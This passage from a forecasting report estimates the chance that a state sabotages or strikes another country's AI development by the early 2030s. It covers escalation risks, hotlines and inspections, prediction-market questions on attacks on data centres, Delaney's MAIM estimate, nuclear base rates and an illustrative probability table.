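Both governments would still have a strong reason to keep the war away from their own territory. China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, but nobody knows whether it would keep that pledge if its mainland were bombed. Hu and colleagues report that many Chinese analysts doubt that a nuclear war could stay limited. They also warn that Beijing might mistake American bombers that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons for the start of a nuclear attack, particularly if its leaders thought the regime or its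 nuclear command was in danger. A raid on data centres deep inside China would create this risk.

### Ways to lower the danger

Delaney describes building data centres far from cities as one way to stabilise MAIM. This would reduce deaths in a strike, and so the pressure to retaliate, but it would also make a strike easier to order. Mueller describes the opposite tactic, in which a government places likely targets near civilians to make its threat to retaliate more believable. Few governments would admit to using their citizens this way, and the tactic conflicts with their legal duty to protect civilians. But the reasoning behind it implies that moving data centres away from cities would weaken deterrence somewhat.

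Hotlines are much cheaper. Hu and colleagues propose supplementing existing US-China channels with direct links between regional commanders, automatic alerts about risky force movements and shared procedures for checking ambiguous incidents. These would help only if both sides used them. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. A hotline would also be of little use after covert sabotage, because a government that denies an attack cannot call to explain the attack's limits. It could be more useful in an open strike, when the attacker could say that its missiles were not nuclear, provided the other side believed it.

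Governments could also announce in advance how they would respond to an attack. Gekker and colleagues propose that the United States write a detailed and mostly secret plan for officials and a short public statement that is deliberately less specific. They mention responses such as sanctions and diplomatic consequences, which carry less risk of war than military retaliation but might not deter a state that feared for its survival. Mueller writes that a precise public threshold would be easier to believe, but that a rival could safely do anything short of it. Leaders also dislike giving up their freedom to decide, and American and Russian leaders have failed to carry out several such threats in the past decade.

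Mutual inspections could show that a data centre was only serving customers, which could prevent a mistaken attack. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the Perry World House collection, think states are unlikely to accept inspections. Nuclear inspectors can visit a power plant without learning much about a country's other weapons. Inspectors of AI might have to examine algorithms and training data that companies and armed forces use for many purposes, and could expose secrets about all of them. Inspections would also show a potential attacker which sites mattered most. Vaynman and Volpe instead propose that leading states and companies agree to make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example by running it on separate hardware. That could reduce attacks on the wrong buildings, but it would not reassure a rival that feared the civilian research itself.

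The leading country could try to reduce that fear by promising not to use powerful AI to threaten its rivals' survival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might make such a promise believable. A president could make it publicly, so that breaking it would damage the country's reputation, but a country with overwhelming power might not care about that, and a later president might have different goals. Delaney mentions the more technical option of adding a ban on helping to overthrow foreign governments to the rules that govern a model's behaviour. The United States might be unwilling to bind itself like this, and China would need a way to check that it had.

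Patell and Guest accept that these promises would probably fail to reassure a rival that was certain of American dominance and hostility. But a real government would be unsure whether such dominance was possible, whether the United States would achieve it and what Washington would do with it, so a modest increase in its confidence might be enough to keep it from attacking.

According to Mueller, backup capacity and better ways to trace attacks have fewer drawbacks because neither gives a country much new power to threaten others. Companies may resist backups because they cost money and reduce efficiency. Better tracing would make a government less likely to retaliate against the wrong country, but knowing who was responsible would also make an attack harder to ignore.

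## What forecasters say about the chance by the early 2030s

No forecasting site or expert panel appears to have asked how likely it is that, by the early 2030s, a state will sabotage or strike another country's AI development to slow it. The forecast on the closest question is 22 percent. Forecasts on related questions range from 7 to 89 percent, largely because they concern different events.

Most of these numbers come from two websites, Metaculus and Manifold. Metaculus combines probabilities that its users submit. On Manifold, users bet a play currency called mana on whether something will happen, and the price of a "yes" share serves as the probability. Any Manifold user can write a question, and the person who wrote it usually decides whether the event has happened.

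### The two closest questions

AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* collects predictions from both sites. On 26 June 2026 it listed "Military operation aims to slow AI development" at 22 percent. The forecast's place in the list suggests a deadline of January 2031. AI Digest doesn't show the rules for this forecast or the number of forecasters. Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* lists a Manifold question with very similar wording, in versions for 2030 and 2035.

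Forecasters could have read "military operation" to mean only bombing, which would exclude nearly all sabotage, including anything the CIA did, or to include cyberattacks by military hackers. On either reading, the target could be a weak country with a small AI programme, which a great power could attack with little fear of retaliation. The figure also predates the CNAS proposal to study strikes on Chinese data centres. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) discusses that proposal as a possible hazard, since no attack had taken place.

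Metaculus has a question with much clearer rules, on whether a state will commit or threaten an act of aggression against another before 2030, explicitly because of the target's real or supposed advances in AI. Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* copies the question and resolves the same way. It stood at 59 percent in September 2025, with ten traders, and Manifold still showed that figure in October.

The question takes its definition of aggression from a 1974 UN General Assembly resolution, which covers uses of armed force such as bombardment. A threat counts if a head of state, senior minister or military leader makes it, even if it is conditional ("do X or we will attack"). Hypothetical threats don't count, and neither do warnings that a state will respond if attacked. The target's "advances" can be as little as buying a lot of compute or intending to develop AI.

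Much of the 59 percent probably reflects the chance of threats, which the question counts along with attacks. If a president told a rival to abandon a training run or face an attack, the question would resolve as yes even if no attack followed, and MAIM relies on threats like this. The question also requires an explicit motive, which lowers the number by excluding sabotage that stays secret and any strike that a government justifies on other grounds. Governments would have good reason to choose other grounds, because a rival's AI research does not give them a right of self-defence.

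Iran's threats against data centres in the Gulf probably don't count, because they sound like warnings of retaliation and Iran was not objecting to the Emirates' progress in AI.

### Attacks on data centres by anyone

Several Manifold questions cover attacks on data centres by anyone, not only states. *Will any data center be attacked to oppose AI development by 2030* was at 89 percent in April 2026. The attack must be physical and serious but need not succeed. The question's creator said it would count if a mob with axes broke into an OpenAI data centre because they hated its latest model, even if guards killed them before they did much damage. In April the creator ruled that a Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman's home didn't count because the damage was too small, though the motive qualified.

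Another question with almost the same deadline, Manifold's *Will a data centre hosting AI be physically attacked*, stood much lower, at 25 percent in October 2025. To count, an attack must hit a site that uses at least half of its computing for AI, and it must shut the site for more than a day, destroy hardware or do damage costing more than $50,000 to repair. There must also be verifiable evidence, such as a manifesto, that the attackers wanted to limit the risks of AI. One trader asked whether an attack meant to keep AI from a particular regime would count, and the rules are unclear. Most security analysts expect a state to have that motive, so a real operation to slow AI might not qualify.

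The stricter rules explain only part of the gap between 25 and 89 percent. The 25 percent figure came six months before the later one, and in between, Iranian drones hit Amazon's sites in the Gulf and a strike hit a university computing centre in Tehran.

Manifold's *Will there be an airstrike on a datacenter before 2035* stood at 68 percent in May 2026, with 70 traders, the most of any question on attacks. The strike need not be motivated by AI, but it must be aimed at a data centre specifically and must not belong to an existing conflict that targets "lots of things, including datacenters". The creator added this exclusion, and offered to compensate people who had lost money, after a trader pointed out that an attack in Ukraine in 2022 seemed to have met the original wording. The creator was inclined not to count the destruction of TSMC's factories, although an attack on chip production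 would delay AI development more than one on data centres.

In June 2026, Manifold's *Will we actually see someone bomb an AI datacenter before 2027* put the chance at 7 percent. Only three people had traded, for a total of about 130 mana. An attack counts whatever its motive, but the target must be an AI data centre, so Iran's March strikes on ordinary cloud sites don't count. In October, Ukrainian drones struck Yandex sites that housed the company's supercomputers, which ran on Nvidia chips. Those strikes may well count. If they do, the bombing came within four months of the June estimate, and probably for reasons that had little to do with slowing AI.

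A broader Manifold question, *Will humans deliberately cause an AI winter*, covers any deliberate slowdown of at least 12 months by 2031, whether through agreement, regulation or destruction. The estimated probability was 24 percent in September 2025. A pause by a few American companies would not count if others kept advancing the frontier. The 24 percent includes the chance of an operation that stops progress everywhere, but a strike that set back one country could happen without counting.

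| Event | Deadline | Date of figure | Forecasters | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state attacks or threatens another, explicitly over AI advances | Before 2030 | October 2025 | 10 | 59% |
| A military operation aims to slow AI development | January 2031 | June 2026 | Not given | 22% |
| Anyone physically attacks a data centre to oppose AI development | 2030 | April 2026 | 21 | 89% |
| Anyone damages an AI data centre to limit AI's risks | End of 2029 | October 2025 | 17 | 25% |
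| Airstrike on a data centre outside an existing wider conflict | Before 2035 | May 2026 | 70 | 68% |
| Anyone bombs an AI data centre, for any reason | Before 2027 | June 2026 | 3 | 7% |
| People deliberately slow AI for at least 12 months, by any means | 2031 | September 2025 | 54 | 24% |

### Whether the Sharif strike counted

On 6 April 2026, Iranian news agencies reported that a US-Israeli strike had damaged the computing centre at Sharif University in Tehran. The next day, a trader argued that this settled two of the Manifold questions.

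On the question about opposing AI development, the trader argued that the attack counted because it hit a data centre that press reports described as the backbone of Iran's AI network. Another trader replied that the attackers had only wanted to hit Iran's capabilities and had shown no concern about the dangers of AI, the subject of the Yudkowsky essay that the question quotes. The question's creator agreed about the lack of concern but thought it didn't matter, because the site "certainly was attacked to oppose AI development, just specifically Iranian AI development". On 17 April the creator was still undecided.

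No public evidence supports that certainty about the motive. The descriptions of the site's importance came largely from Iranian media, including an agency affiliated with the Revolutionary Guards, which might have exaggerated the loss. The trader who wanted a "yes" had also just bet 1,000 mana on it, about a third of the question's total trading volume. The price of 89 percent therefore includes the chance that the creator would count an attack that had already happened, which makes it a poor guide to future attacks.

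The dispute over the airstrike question was about its wording on an existing conflict. The trader thought this wording excluded only incidental damage from a broad bombing campaign. Read literally, the trader argued, it would require the data centre to be the first target in a war, which is unrealistic because an attacker would destroy air defences first. The argument has some merit, and the question's creator had once agreed that a war begun to reach a data centre would count. But others pointed out that strikes on data centres in Ukraine had not counted because of the existing conflict there, and that the United States and Israel seemed to be running out of targets in Iran by then.

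The opponents had the better reading, because the war was five weeks old and had begun for other reasons.

### Delaney's estimate for China and the United States

The most explicit estimate from a specialist is in Delaney's review of the MAIM literature. Delaney assigns a probability to each of three premises, and states the second and third on the condition that the earlier ones hold:

1. China expects to lose almost all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 percent).
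2. China then takes action that delays American AI development by at least six months (60 percent).
3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

The product is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 percent. Delaney describes this as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by at least six months. But the second premise already includes a six-month delay, so the chance of effective attacks is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent. That 42 percent includes the 25 percent chance that the attacks work and the United States then holds back, and a 17 percent chance that China gets the six-month delay but the United States carries on.

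Both figures leave out a possibility that Delaney mentions elsewhere in the review. If Washington expected attacks and thought it would have to give in, it might never visibly race. The threat would then have slowed AI development without any operation.

Delaney calls the premises "largely independent", but multiplying the percentages does not require independence if each percentage is conditional on the earlier premises, as their wording implies. If the percentages are not conditional, the chance that the first two premises both hold could be anywhere from 30 to 60 percent. Delaney also notes that the third premise affects the second, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

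Delaney's 60 percent for the second premise looks high, because six months is a long delay to cause. In Dean's forecast, Chinese sabotage slows the American project by 5 percent at the end of 2027, and at that rate a six-month delay would take ten years to build up. In the earlier worked example, destroying 90 percent of a country's chips in one strike delays it by four to eight months, but China would struggle to carry out such a strike. Delaney's number makes more sense if China could do something no one has yet demonstrated, such as repeatedly damaging equipment that takes months to replace.

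The estimate covers only Chinese attacks on the United States and has no deadline. Converting it into a forecast for the early 2030s means multiplying it by the chance that American AI comes close enough to superintelligence by then to provoke China. If that chance is one in two by the end of 2032, the 42 percent becomes 21 percent. This is almost the same as AI Digest's figure, but the match is a coincidence, because AI Digest's question covers any attacker and requires no particular delay.

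### Expert surveys and neighbouring forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and the public, conducted in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. If such an event happens, the experts think there is a one-in-four chance it will happen by 2031. These forecasts cover harm caused by AI, and the published highlights include no probability for attacks on AI projects.

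The same experts gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. That is more than twice the chance AI Digest lists for a military operation, which is consistent with governments finding it much easier to act at home. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count this because the models were already on the market. A real operation to slow AI development could also fall narrowly outside the terms of a forecast.

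*How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal's survey of foreign-policy experts with 362 responses, asked what a conflict between the United States and China would do to AI, but did not report how likely one was. Fifty-three percent thought a conflict would concentrate AI capabilities in fewer hands. Respondents were split on how many actors would be able to build frontier AI in 2035, with 46 percent expecting two or three and others expecting dozens. If dozens can build it, a state gains much less by attacking one of them.

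The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* surveyed nearly 450 experts in late 2025. Based on their answers, it describes a future with both a war over Taiwan and AI that matches or surpasses human abilities. In that future, the motive for any attack on AI projects would be hard to identify.

RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash have studied the question without giving a numerical probability. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* sets out the variables that push states towards preventive war. A version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applies them to three scenarios and finds the probability of war low in absolute terms. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. Delaney's calculation leaves out this case, in which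 the leader attacks the follower.

In October 2025, 60 Metaculus forecasters also gave only an 8 percent chance of a third world war within five years of AGI's arrival. But on a question posed by Aldred (2024), Metaculus forecasters gave a 30 percent chance that nuclear deterrence would no longer hold five years after AGI. A government that believed deterrence no longer held would have less reason to hold back from a strike.

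### Base rates and the record of such forecasts

The history of nuclear programmes offers a base rate, though it depends on which cases are counted. Since 1941, states have bombed nuclear programmes outside a full-scale war about three times, in 1981, 2007 and 2025, each time against a state without nuclear weapons. At that rate, the chance of at least one such strike in any six years is about 19 percent.

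In the 77 years since a second country acquired nuclear weapons, no nuclear power is known to have openly attacked another's nuclear programme. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, puts the chance of a first one in the next m years, after n years without any, at m/(n + m + 1). With n = 77 and m = 6, this gives about 7 percent. The rule starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely, so it tends to overestimate the chance of rare events. For an open strike between the United States and China, 7 percent is therefore closer to an upper limit than a best guess, unless superintelligence frightens leaders much more than nuclear weapons did.

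Sabotage has a higher base rate, since both Iraq's and Iran's programmes were sabotaged before they were bombed, but forecasters still give low odds to state cyberattacks with visible effects. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which runs a public forecasting site, asked whether a state would use AI in a cyberattack that disrupted critical infrastructure in a G20 country before July 2026. The final crowd forecast was 4 percent, and no such attack happened. The initiative's *Will Russia invade Estonia, Latvia, and/or Lithuania before 1 April 2027* also shows a late 2025 crowd forecast of a 6 percent chance that a Russian cyberattack would physically damage energy or transport systems, or hurt people, in a NATO country within 18 months. The forecast was that low even though a war was under way in Europe.

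The Manifold prices on attacks deserve less weight than any of these. They come from markets with three, ten or 21 traders, where one person with a strong opinion can move the price a long way. A trader who thinks a price is wrong has little reason to tie up play money for four years to correct it. Kendiukhov warns that many of the markets listed in *AI Doom Markets* are thinly traded, and a reader replied that some are "mana-weighted polls", since nobody can collect winnings after human extinction. That objection is weaker for markets on attacks on AI, because most traders would survive an attack and could collect their winnings.

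Forecasters also have trouble predicting AI itself. According to *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, many people once expected very rapid progress to begin around 2027, but some of the forecasters behind AI 2027 now expect superintelligence in the 2030s.

### An illustrative estimate to the end of 2032

Multiplying three probabilities, A × B × C, gives an estimate of the chance of an operation before the end of 2032. A is the chance that, by then, the leaders of a state capable of acting believe that a rival is approaching AI that would give it decisive power. B is the chance that leaders with this belief order an operation to slow the rival down. C is the chance that the operation, once ordered, takes place before the end of 2032 and before the rival succeeds. An operation counts regardless of how much it delays the rival. The values below are rough judgements for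 illustration.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: leaders see decisive AI coming | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| B: they choose covert sabotage | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| C: they carry it out in time | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| **Chance of covert sabotage** | **3%** | **14%** | **44%** |
| B: they choose an open strike | 2% | 6% | 20% |
| C: they carry it out in time | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| **Chance of an open strike** | **0.3%** | **2%** | **11%** |

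The middle value for A rests partly on technical forecasts. In June 2026, about 1,700 forecasters on Metaculus had a median of June 2028 for a weak form of AGI. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, from August 2025, estimated another 32 months after that to superintelligence. Adding the two gives early 2031, but this is a rough method, and the estimates were made almost a year apart. A also depends on whether leaders believe in the danger. Chinese scepticism about language models lowers A, but a government could also fear a superintelligence that never arrives, so the technical forecasts don't set an upper limit on A.

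For covert sabotage, the high value of B is a little above Delaney's 60 percent, because Delaney counts only sabotage that gains six months. A frightened government would find a deniable operation much easier to approve than a bombing. The low value reflects the possibility that a state able to steal its rival's models would prefer to leave the laboratory running.

There is very little evidence on whether leaders would choose an open strike. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports a small experiment with 42 people from a LessWrong channel on the messaging app Telegram. About half imagined being the US president in a scenario where a Chinese AI had begun improving itself rapidly and would soon control China's military, and every adviser recommended an immediate strike. In that group, 38 percent authorised the strike. If 21 people read the scenario, that is eight of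 them, and the margin of error runs from about 20 to 60 percent. The participants were unusually interested in AI risk, and nobody would die if they chose wrongly. A real president would probably also have divided advisers, and generals explaining what Chinese missiles could do. The high case therefore uses about half the experiment's figure, and the low case stays close to nuclear powers' record of leaving each other's programmes alone.

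The values of C reflect the different obstacles to sabotage and open strikes. Saboteurs may need years to get into a system, as they did with Stuxnet, but an intelligence agency can start before its leaders decide to act. Missiles are ready sooner, but an open strike is more likely to come too late because leaders would want better evidence before ordering one and would probably try sabotage first.

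For open strikes, B varies tenfold between the low and high cases, while A and C each vary by a factor of about two. Better knowledge of how leaders in Washington, Beijing and Moscow think about war would therefore narrow the range more than better forecasts of AI progress. Stronger belief in powerful AI would raise both A and B, so a single frightening demonstration could move an estimate from the middle column towards the high one.

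The middle estimates put the chance of some operation, covert or open, at 14 to 16 percent, depending on how often the two occur together. Even with the high values of A and C, open strikes alone would reach AI Digest's 22 percent only if leaders who saw the danger chose open force about 39 percent of the time. Almost exactly that share of the LessWrong readers chose it, but it seems too high for a cabinet facing a nuclear power. A 22 percent chance would also fit badly with forecasts of nuclear war. If open strikes between the United States and China were that likely and one in ten led to a nuclear exchange, they would add 2.2 percentage points of risk, more than the 1.3 percent that Hu and colleagues' panel gave for all causes before 2030.

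Part of the difference could come from attacks that the illustration leaves out. A strong state might bomb a weak one's AI programme because it feared that AI would improve the weak state's weapons or cyberattacks, even if it did not expect that state to dominate anyone. A state fighting an ordinary war might target an AI site partly to hold back its enemy's technology, as Ukraine may have done at Balakovo. A state might also attack to enforce a treaty, but this is unlikely by 2032. Metaculus forecasters gave only a 16 percent chance to any US-China treaty that controls or monitors AI development by 2030.

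Forecasting questions can also miss covert operations, because they can only count those that become public by the deadline. Stuxnet became public in 2010, but a detailed account of the American decisions behind it did not appear until 2012. If a third of sabotage operations came to light by the deadline, a 14 percent chance of an operation would mean a less than 5 percent chance of a publicly known one. If only one operation in five delayed AI development by six months, the chance of a successful one, public or not, would be about 3 percent. The public record can also overstate sabotage, because a company with a failed training run might find it convenient to blame a foreign government.
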